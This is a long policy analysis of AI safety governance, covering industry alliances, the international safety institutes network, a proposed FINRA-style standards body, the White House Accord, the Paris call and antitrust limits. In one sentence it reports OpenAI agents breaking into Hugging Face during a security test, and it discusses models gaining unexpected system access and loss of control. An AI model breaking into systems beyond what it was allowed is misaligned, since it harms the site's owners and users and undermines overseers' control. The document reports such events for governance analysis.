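The charity's board includes Rebecca Weiss, the executive director of MLCommons. A shared director is an easy and effective way to keep the two organisations in touch, since she knows what both are planning. But she owes duties to both, and cannot share one's confidential business with the other just because it would be useful.

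Membership has grown to more than 200 organisations. The association's Platinum members get a seat on its policy steering committee, and Gold members vote for the committee. Dues pay for public campaigns and for briefing Congress and federal agencies. The AI Alliance sees "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and intends to resist it. This is a legitimate aim for a trade association, but it makes the AI Alliance a poor neutral host for discussions that include developers who think some models are too dangerous to release openly.

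The AI Alliance's arrangement for projects is better suited to an umbrella, because a member body can cooperate without handing over its work. A "Supported" project stays under the control of the member that runs it and receives specific help. A "Core" project moves into the Alliance's repository, and the Alliance governs it and provides computing resources, legal help and fundraising.

The AI Alliance's safety projects mostly help businesses that build products on existing models. They include techniques for testing AI agents and an introduction to evaluation for all kinds of AI builders. The Alliance's Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative planned leaderboards where users could search for a test, see how popular open models had done on it, and download the software to run it themselves. None of this work needs a confidential channel, and a frontier developer that made a dangerous discovery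 would have little reason to take it to the Alliance.

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is a weaker example of an alliance of alliances, because its partners are mainly companies, such as Adobe and Capital One. It builds on work by the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Launch AI Security Alliance*, but an alliance can use another body's work without an umbrella organization.

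### Partnerships between two bodies

Two organisations can get many of the benefits of an umbrella organisation by making an agreement directly with each other. MLCommons signed a memorandum of intent in May 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's government set up to develop AI testing tools. They agreed to work on common safety benchmarks, and the Chinese-language trial of AILuminate followed a year later.

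The partnership avoided the delegation problem because both bodies already built tests and neither had to promise anything on behalf of a developer. A joint benchmark falls short of mutual recognition, in which MLCommons would accept a grade that a Singaporean tester had awarded using a different test.

### China's AI Industry Alliance

The obvious Chinese member of an umbrella body would be the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes such alliances as part of the Chinese leadership's industrial strategy for AI. They bring together companies, universities and local governments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AIIA, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The same ministry oversees the China Academy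 of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that provides the AIIA's secretariat.

The AIIA is much larger than the Frontier Model Forum, with 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). It published 58 technical specifications in 2025. At the February meeting it released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, a system for testing models, but officials spent much of the meeting on manufacturing, chips and industrial applications.

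In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent and Zhipu, as well as the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Moonshot was not among these first signatories. The companies made six commitments:

- They would appoint a safety leader and team, set realistic risk baselines, and take suitable precautions when releasing open models.
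- Before releasing or updating a model, they would test it with specialists who try to make it fail.
- They would protect training data, business secrets and users' information.
- They would monitor the security of their infrastructure and prepare for incidents.
- They would disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they pose.
- They would research the risks of frontier applications such as agents and robots, and publish their findings.

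Singer thinks the Seoul commitments of 2024 directly inspired the Chinese text, because the wording is so close. The largest difference is that the Seoul text centres on risk thresholds, while the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open models. The Chinese text does not commit a company to hold back a dangerous model or to warn another developer about one, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

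The government's role may give the commitments more force than their wording suggests, because a company has reason to take a pledge seriously if it expects the pledge to become law. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work.

CAICT and several research institutions released a follow-up framework in Shanghai in July 2025, which the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) republished. The framework has seven commitments, including a new one on international cooperation that covers sharing experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks. The sixth now also calls for assessing how people might misuse frontier systems. CAICT promised to implement the framework with the signatories through disclosure and testing.

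AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) treats DeepSeek's absence from this second round as a worrying sign. That may read too much into the absence, since the framework is presented as an initiative of research institutions, and DeepSeek and other developers had reportedly published accounts that month of how they had carried out the first commitments. The article also criticizes the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, none of which had fulfilled them. That criticism is harder to answer, although companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

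The institutions behind the framework belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name includes the word for "network". CnAISDA is closer to an umbrella body than the AIIA is. It links Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, and CAICT connects it to the AIIA's companies. In 2025, though, it had no dedicated staff or budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Foreign alliances may therefore find it easy to talk to, but it has shown little power over Chinese developers.

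Chinese companies have also bypassed their alliance. MLex (2025) reported that more of them had joined the Seoul list directly in February 2025. For a public pledge, signing directly is simpler than arranging an agreement between alliances, and it makes clear which companies have made the promise.

### The network of government institutes

States have built a network with the same structure, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which take part through their institutes or similar bodies. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the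 UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The delegation problem exists here too, because an institute cannot commit its government to a law or a developer to a test. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft helped fund, described a network whose default was to act by consensus or let members opt in to projects. The paper also warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

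The institutes have been able to run joint tests because they chose suitable models. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so the institutes did not need a developer's consent and had no trade secrets to protect. The experts found that small differences in method affected the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Jointly testing an unreleased model would be much harder for the network.

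The joint texts took time. In February 2026, 15 months after the first meeting, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the first full guidance document was ready in July. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. This work is useful, and it concerns things that institutes control.

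Company participation in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was in dispute before the network first met. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wanted companies' expertise but feared that companies would capture the network, or appear to. They proposed three tiers: countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies could at most be observers in particular working groups. Selected Chinese researchers or university centres might join as associates or observers, even if members would not accept the Chinese government.

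Observer status would limit the companies' formal power, but they would still have influence through the models they control. Adan and colleagues point out that a developer may be less willing to let one institute test its models if it knows that nine others will see the results. Industry and civil society representatives attended the network's July 2026 gathering in Seoul, while the ten members remained the same.

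### A warning from the Forum to the Chinese alliance

Suppose an American developer finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It expects Chinese developers to reach the same capability within a year and to release the models for download, after which nobody could recall them. It would like them to test for the capability before releasing the models. The Frontier Model Forum and the AIIA have agreed to pass on such warnings.

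| Step | Who would have to approve | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells the Forum | Its managers and lawyers | The warning shows competitors how far its model has got |
| The Forum passes the warning on | The developer and probably the other five members | The existing agreement covers members only |
| The warning leaves the United States | Export lawyers, perhaps the Commerce Department | Unpublished technical details may need a licence |
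| The AIIA distributes it | CAICT, probably after consulting the ministry | The commitments set up no confidential channel |
| A Chinese developer acts on it | That developer | No agreed threshold obliges it to test again or delay |

The first step is harder than it looks. The Forum's agreement covers capabilities of concern, but sharing is voluntary, and a developer that hesitates to warn five American competitors will hesitate more if the warning may be passed on to China.

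The warning would most likely stall before it left the United States. The Forum would need new terms for outside recipients, and its members might object to two of the AIIA's signatories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, because Anthropic has accused both of copying its models. Several other signatories, including Huawei, iFlytek and Zhipu, are on the US Entity List. According to AI Frontiers, the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its boundaries are unclear for technical subjects like AI. Lawyers who are unsure will usually advise a company to wait. If government testers had helped find the capability in a classified setting, their agency could block the warning.

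CAICT would have to choose the recipients on the Chinese side. Sending the warning to all 1,439 members would amount to publishing it, so CAICT would more plausibly send it to the 17 signatories. The American developer would also have to assume that the ministry would learn what CAICT knew. A Chinese developer sending a warning the other way would have a similar worry, since the Forum's members work closely with the US government.

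Even willing participants would fail to pass on some warnings. If each of the five approvals had an independent 90% chance, a warning would get through 59% of the time. At 70% each, it would get through 17% of the time. Real approvals are not independent, because one political crisis could block several at once, but a warning that needs many approvals can fail to get through even when each approval seems likely.

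The developer could improve its chances by removing details. It might report only that models above a certain score on a public test can carry out serious intrusions, and recommend a particular kind of test before release. This would reveal little about its training methods, and the recipients would still know what to look for. But a warning with so little detail could almost be published, and publication would reach developers outside both alliances on the same day. The main advantage of the private link would be a named contact who could vouch for the warning and answer questions.

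### Reach and neutrality against delay and leaks

The best argument for an umbrella alliance is that it can connect many companies with few agreements. Pairing each of the Forum's six American members with each of the 17 Chinese signatories would take 102 separate agreements. One agreement between their alliances could cover them all, and neither side would have to admit the other's companies as members. This could matter politically, because a company can more easily defend receiving a warning through its own trade body than joining a foreign rival's.

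Neutrality would still be hard. The AIIA follows a ministry's guidance, and American companies govern the Forum. The AI Alliance campaigns for open models, and the institutes' network excludes China. A new umbrella alliance could rotate its chair and split its costs, but Washington and Beijing could still pressure the member alliances under their jurisdiction.

Delay matters less for a test method than for a warning. Evaluators can still use guidance that took 20 months to agree on, though they may have to update it for newer models, but a flaw that attackers are already exploiting needs a response within days or hours. The same approvals also tend to weaken what is agreed, because each alliance has usually compromised among its own members before it negotiates with the others.

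The risk of leaks is the strongest reason to keep live jailbreaks and hazardous biological details out of an umbrella body. A secret shared through the link between the Forum and the AIIA would be within reach of 23 companies, two secretariats and probably at least one government. Even the institutes' network, whose members are mostly close allies, has been cautious. UK AISI describes a paper in which Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about evaluations but would withhold sensitive biological or cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

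A modest link could avoid most of these problems. The Forum and the AIIA could exchange public test methods and definitions, name contacts, and rehearse by sending an invented warning. The Chinese signatories have already promised to appoint safety leaders, so CAICT should be able to draw up a list of recipients. The rehearsal would show how many recipients answered and how long the message took, without risking real secrets.

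## A self-regulatory standards body

The Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and the Linux Foundation have no published power to make a developer fix a dangerous model or delay its release. A self-regulatory organisation can have such power over the firms in its industry, usually because a law grants it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to model their planned standards body, SAFA, on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. But most of FINRA's power comes from a federal law that has no equivalent for AI.

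### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees about 3,000 brokerage firms. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Its legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets.

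FINRA membership is compulsory in practice. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. People who sell investments for these firms must also register, and most have to pass FINRA's exams first.

FINRA writes rules for its members, for instance on what they may claim in advertisements. It sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

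FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the others at least once every four years. They can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can bar people from the industry for refusing. If it finds a violation, it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million, a record penalty at the time. Firms can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

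Government supervision also protects FINRA's powers from legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business without such a review. An AI body with the power to keep developers off the market would probably face the same objection.

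An organisation that AI developers set up by themselves would have none of this legal backing.

| | FINRA | An AI body without government backing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Brokers that deal with the public must join | Developers can stay out or leave |
| Rules | Bind every member once the SEC approves them | Bind only companies that accept them by contract |
| Examinations | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Examiners see only what members have agreed to show |
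| Penalties | Fines, suspension, or expulsion from the business | Contractual penalties or loss of a certificate |
| Supervision | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | None, unless the founders arrange it |

Compulsory membership would be the hardest of these to replace. A developer facing a large penalty could resign and keep selling its models, while a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading with the public. Customers could partly replace that compulsion by refusing to buy from developers that lack a certificate. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies enforce their data security standard in roughly this way, through contracts that reach individual shops.

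FINRA also has far more members than an AI body would have. If three developers paid equal shares of an organisation's budget, expelling one would cost it a third of its income. Large brokers pay FINRA much more than small ones do, but it can still afford to lose almost any single member.

### Hassabis's proposal and the White House draft

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan for a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

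Independent technical experts would sit on the board, and the federal government would oversee the body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis thought funding should "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

The companies had a practical reason to want a predictable process. In June the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in response. OpenAI had significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella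 of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan.

The White House was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The people who described the proposal to Bloomberg could not say what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because its expertise is in securities and it has little experience with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

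The proposal got as far as a draft executive order and then stalled. Stan reports that the draft won too little support within the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

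### The plan for SAFA

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. Pressure had been growing since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea.

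The more detailed plan reported on 24 September comes from unnamed people. The working group has discussed four functions for SAFA, according to 李:

- It would support third parties that test models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would set qualifications for independent auditors and certify those who meet them.

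The third function could make a large difference to the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which each company sets its own risk threshold. SAFA could define a common threshold, or at least a common way to measure how close a model is to one. Agreeing on this would be difficult, because a strict definition could delay one founding company's next product but not its competitors'.

Auditor qualifications would be easier to agree on and could be useful soon. A developer can currently hire almost anyone and call the result an independent audit. SAFA could require auditors to disclose their financial ties, avoid selling other services to the developers they audit, and show that they know how to test frontier models. However, developers would then control who may audit them, so SAFA would need people from outside the companies to decide who qualifies.

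The incident rules would have to specify who receives reports. A report to SAFA alone would reach only an organisation the developers created. The Frontier Model Forum already gives its members a way to exchange warnings, so a second confidential channel could leave them unsure where to send a warning.

The possible leaders included well-known figures from both political parties. The working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The group had also considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises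 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. He would bring rare expertise, but people with that expertise often have ties to the developers, the government or both.

As of early December 2026, neither the three companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced or reported a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. The Information's sources had hoped it would launch by early 2027.

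### Scope, testing and enforcement

SAFA would set the criteria for which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but could be included later if their models became capable enough. SAFA could therefore write a standard for Meta without Meta's agreement. But without legal powers, it could not make Meta follow the standard, and Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety rules.

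Open models need a pre-release test more than closed ones do, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. But a standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic based on their own products might require developers to monitor users and block dangerous accounts. The developer of an open model cannot do either once somebody runs it on a private computer. SAFA would have to insist on these controls and effectively exclude open models, or exempt open models and find another way to judge whether releasing one was safe enough.

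The division of work with CAISI is also unsettled. Some people in the working group doubt that the centre has enough resources to test increasingly complex models, and want SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Others are not yet convinced that SAFA should test models at all. ETV Bharat mentions similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's technical expertise.

A sensible division would leave classified testing to CAISI and have SAFA work on common methods and risks that do not require secret information. The two organisations would need to agree on what happens when their results differ. If developers could choose between them, they would have a reason to prefer the more lenient tester or to publicise only the better result. SAFA's work also overlaps somewhat with the Appia Foundation's planned specifications for people who assess AI systems.

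Nobody has publicly explained what SAFA could do to a developer that broke its rules. Its founders could agree in advance to let it publish violations, fine members or withdraw a certificate. They could also commit to follow its decisions for several years, so that a company could not resign as soon as it got a bad result. Without terms like these, SAFA would have about as much power over its members as the Frontier Model Forum has now.

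### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, carries an analysis that describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the possibility that a model will gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
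2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from both and makes sure that managers act on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This promise most clearly needs a host, since somebody has to organise the meetings, draft the standards and keep them up to date. The Accord does not name an organisation to do this. The signatories include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which is among SAFA's three founders. If SAFA took on the work, it would have to either ask these companies to follow rules they had no part in writing or let them join, even though the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the White House's plan for a supervised body.

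Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no supervising agency. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to discuss implementing the Accord. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the companies had agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" hold a first meeting of each board committee to review compliance.

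These deadlines make the Accord more concrete, but the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due and before anyone has set common qualifications for auditors. Without a common standard, auditors could begin by examining how a company makes decisions, but they would struggle to say whether its controls were as good as a competitor's.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce these commitments by acting against companies that make them publicly and then break them. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk. A case about whether its controls were "robust" would be much harder to win, because the Accord does not define the word.

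### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security, which its first signatories endorsed on 9 November 2026, has more governments behind it but fewer of the leading developers. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list:

- The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
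- Four civil society organisations signed: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon and xAI did not sign either. Bessent and the leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but none of their governments signed. According to the German news report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. The call remains open to new signatories.

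ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in the most detail. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. The framework will build on the international network of government AI institutes and focus particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. Evaluators will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and a public repository will collect them.

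Developers promise to disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. All signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a new international mechanism for this. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

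| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six, excluding the United States and China |
| Companies | Six | Ten |
| Outside scrutiny | An auditor that each company hires | Qualified independent experts |
| Publication | No duty to publish audit reports | Non-sensitive results in a public repository |
| Joint work | Regular meetings on standards | Common evaluations, early warnings and incident reporting |
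| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None in the French communiqué, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Companies would cooperate more under the Paris call, but the Accord has firmer dates, and more of the largest US developers signed it. Neither text provides a penalty. The Paris commitments need two hosts, an open one for the repository of test results and a confidential one for early warnings. The government institutes could run the repository, but a warning exchange that excluded Google would leave out one of the companies most likely to need the warnings.

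### The case for letting the industry regulate itself

An industry body can start work before Congress acts. Legislation made little progress before the November 2026 elections, while the Accord's signatories went from a one-page text to dated milestones in about two months. But self-regulation is not always this fast. The Frontier Model Forum took more than a year and a half to agree on its information-sharing terms. The White House probably helped speed up the Accord by calling the companies to both meetings and announcing their deadlines.

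Developers also employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. An organisation that employs such experts can revise a test when attackers find a new method, without new legislation. The Cato Institute likes the Accord partly for this flexibility, and because developers can choose their auditors without waiting for a government to license them. It adds that audit records could help a judge tell a reckless developer from one that had an unforeseeable accident.

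Self-regulation might also restrain governments. Silicon Valley leaders had complained that the government's moves to slow the release of new models were ad hoc, according to Claims Journal. A respected standards body could give officials a common reference for deciding when a model is too dangerous. But the Cato Institute worries that the Accord does not limit what the government may do to a company. An agency could fine a company over a poor audit, or impose export controls despite a good one.

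### Capture, entry barriers and weak sanctions

Capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the bonds they sold, so an agency that gave harsh ratings could lose business to a competitor. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives. This may not be enough, because the public representatives can develop conflicts of interest over time.

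Smaller developers worry about entry barriers. In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His accusation is partly about competition law, but he accepts that AI needs rules and also objects to who writes them. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Gomez doesn't oppose all safety commitments.

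The size of the barrier would depend on where SAFA set its threshold. If it assessed only the most capable models, many small companies would never have to pay. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earned $10 billion, but 10% from one that earned $100 million. A small company that built a highly capable model could be as dangerous as a large one, so a cheaper assessment or a subsidy would make more sense than an exemption.

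The critics' best-supported complaint is that sanctions are weak. The Accord and the Paris call have no penalties, and SAFA's penalties are unknown. According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem.

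Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a way to add sanctions without waiting for the US government. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members should make access to their markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release testing. If enough countries took part, even a developer that rejected SAFA would have a commercial reason to comply. The countries would first have to agree on requirements and accept that some of their own businesses might lose access to the newest models.

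### What the Council on Foreign Relations authors would require

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, think a FINRA-style body could work if its founders get several design choices right from the start. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and coauthor Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know how government agencies test technology.

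Their main condition is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry should pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies could fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

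This would stop a developer from using its fees to influence what counts as a pass. SAFA as reported would fail the condition, because developers are designing the body that would write the standards, and Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money. The CFR paper does not identify who would pay instead. The government would be the obvious source, but the White House has left the next step to the companies, and a future administration could cut the budget. Separating the jobs would not remove every conflict of interest. A Google engineer is president of MLCommons, and the Center for Democracy & Technology has accepted donations from technology companies.

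Under the second condition, developers would sign multi-year agreements both to pay and to give evaluators access to their models, including models they use only internally. Developers could not keep paying while quietly withdrawing access. At present, evaluators need a company's permission for each release and usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Evaluators would also need rules for handling secret findings before they made any. FINRA has never had to handle an examination result that was a national security secret, but an AI evaluator could find that a model can break into military networks. An organisation with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would also be a prime target for spies. Under the proposal, a small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The public would see ratings,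 each developer would see the confidential findings about its own models, and only people with clearance would see the most dangerous details.

Two further conditions concern the quality of the evaluations. Evaluators need stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that good ones do not treat the job as a step towards employment at a developer. The body should also admit that its early results are provisional. Models change after a test, and scientists have not settled how to measure many of the risks, so the proposal is to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of giving a model a permanent pass. This fits the Accord's audits fairly well, since those also examine a company's controls, but a buyer would still have no simple answer about whether a particular model was safe.

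Finally, allied governments and public interest groups should have reserved seats, with protected funding for work on privacy and other social effects. Without such seats, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may refuse to rely on an American organisation's certificates. The six governments that signed the Paris call are natural candidates for some of these seats because they have promised to develop a common evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of SAFA's three founders.

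## Competition law and the protection of shared information

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote common rules through a standards body, that would involve an agreement between competitors, regardless of who else sat on its board. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings also involves an agreement between competitors. US antitrust law applies to both, and a good safety reason does not exempt them.

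### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

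The choice of standard often decides the case. For a per se violation, the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff usually has to show harm in a defined market, which requires expensive economic evidence, and defendants win most of these cases. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes. The FTC, state attorneys general and customers can bring civil cases, so if a company satisfies one of them, the others may still sue.

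Under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept a defence that competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers can argue that sharing a jailbreak improves each company's product, which counts as a benefit to competition. If they argue that they agreed to race less because racing is dangerous, they come close to the engineers' defence.

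Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that pauses on its own does not violate it, even if a competitor later pauses for its own reasons.

### From sharing a jailbreak to slowing training

Sharing a jailbreak carries the least risk because it is technical information about a fault, which recipients can use without learning anyone's prices or plans. The exchange becomes riskier if the sender adds that the flaw will delay its next model by a month, or if the recipients agree on what to do about it. For example, developers may tell one another which accounts seem to be copying their models. If they then agreed not to serve a particular customer, a court could treat this as a boycott. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to assess developers' exchange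 of information about Chinese competitors but said his division was monitoring the area.

Building a common test is also fairly safe. It is joint research, which courts normally assess under the rule of reason, and the result can improve every participant's product. The main danger is that competitors may learn from an unreleased model's test scores when it will be ready. Felstead sees the same risk whenever one developer gets access to another's unreleased models.

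Competition law probably allows developers to agree on how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, if each company decides for itself what to do with the result. Agreeing to withhold any model that scores above a certain level is riskier, because it restricts what each company may sell. The developers' best defence would be the ancillary restraints doctrine, which allows a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Eleven states and the District of Columbia want the federal agencies to apply this doctrine strictly, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They argue that a restriction does not qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project. The defence might fail because a joint testing programme can work without a ban on releases.

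A safety threshold can also exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private fire safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. Developers of closed models would run a similar antitrust risk if, without a good technical reason, they wrote a safety threshold that open models could not meet.

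Agreeing to slow training carries the most legal risk of the four. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save it. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled illegal a boycott for higher fees by lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence.

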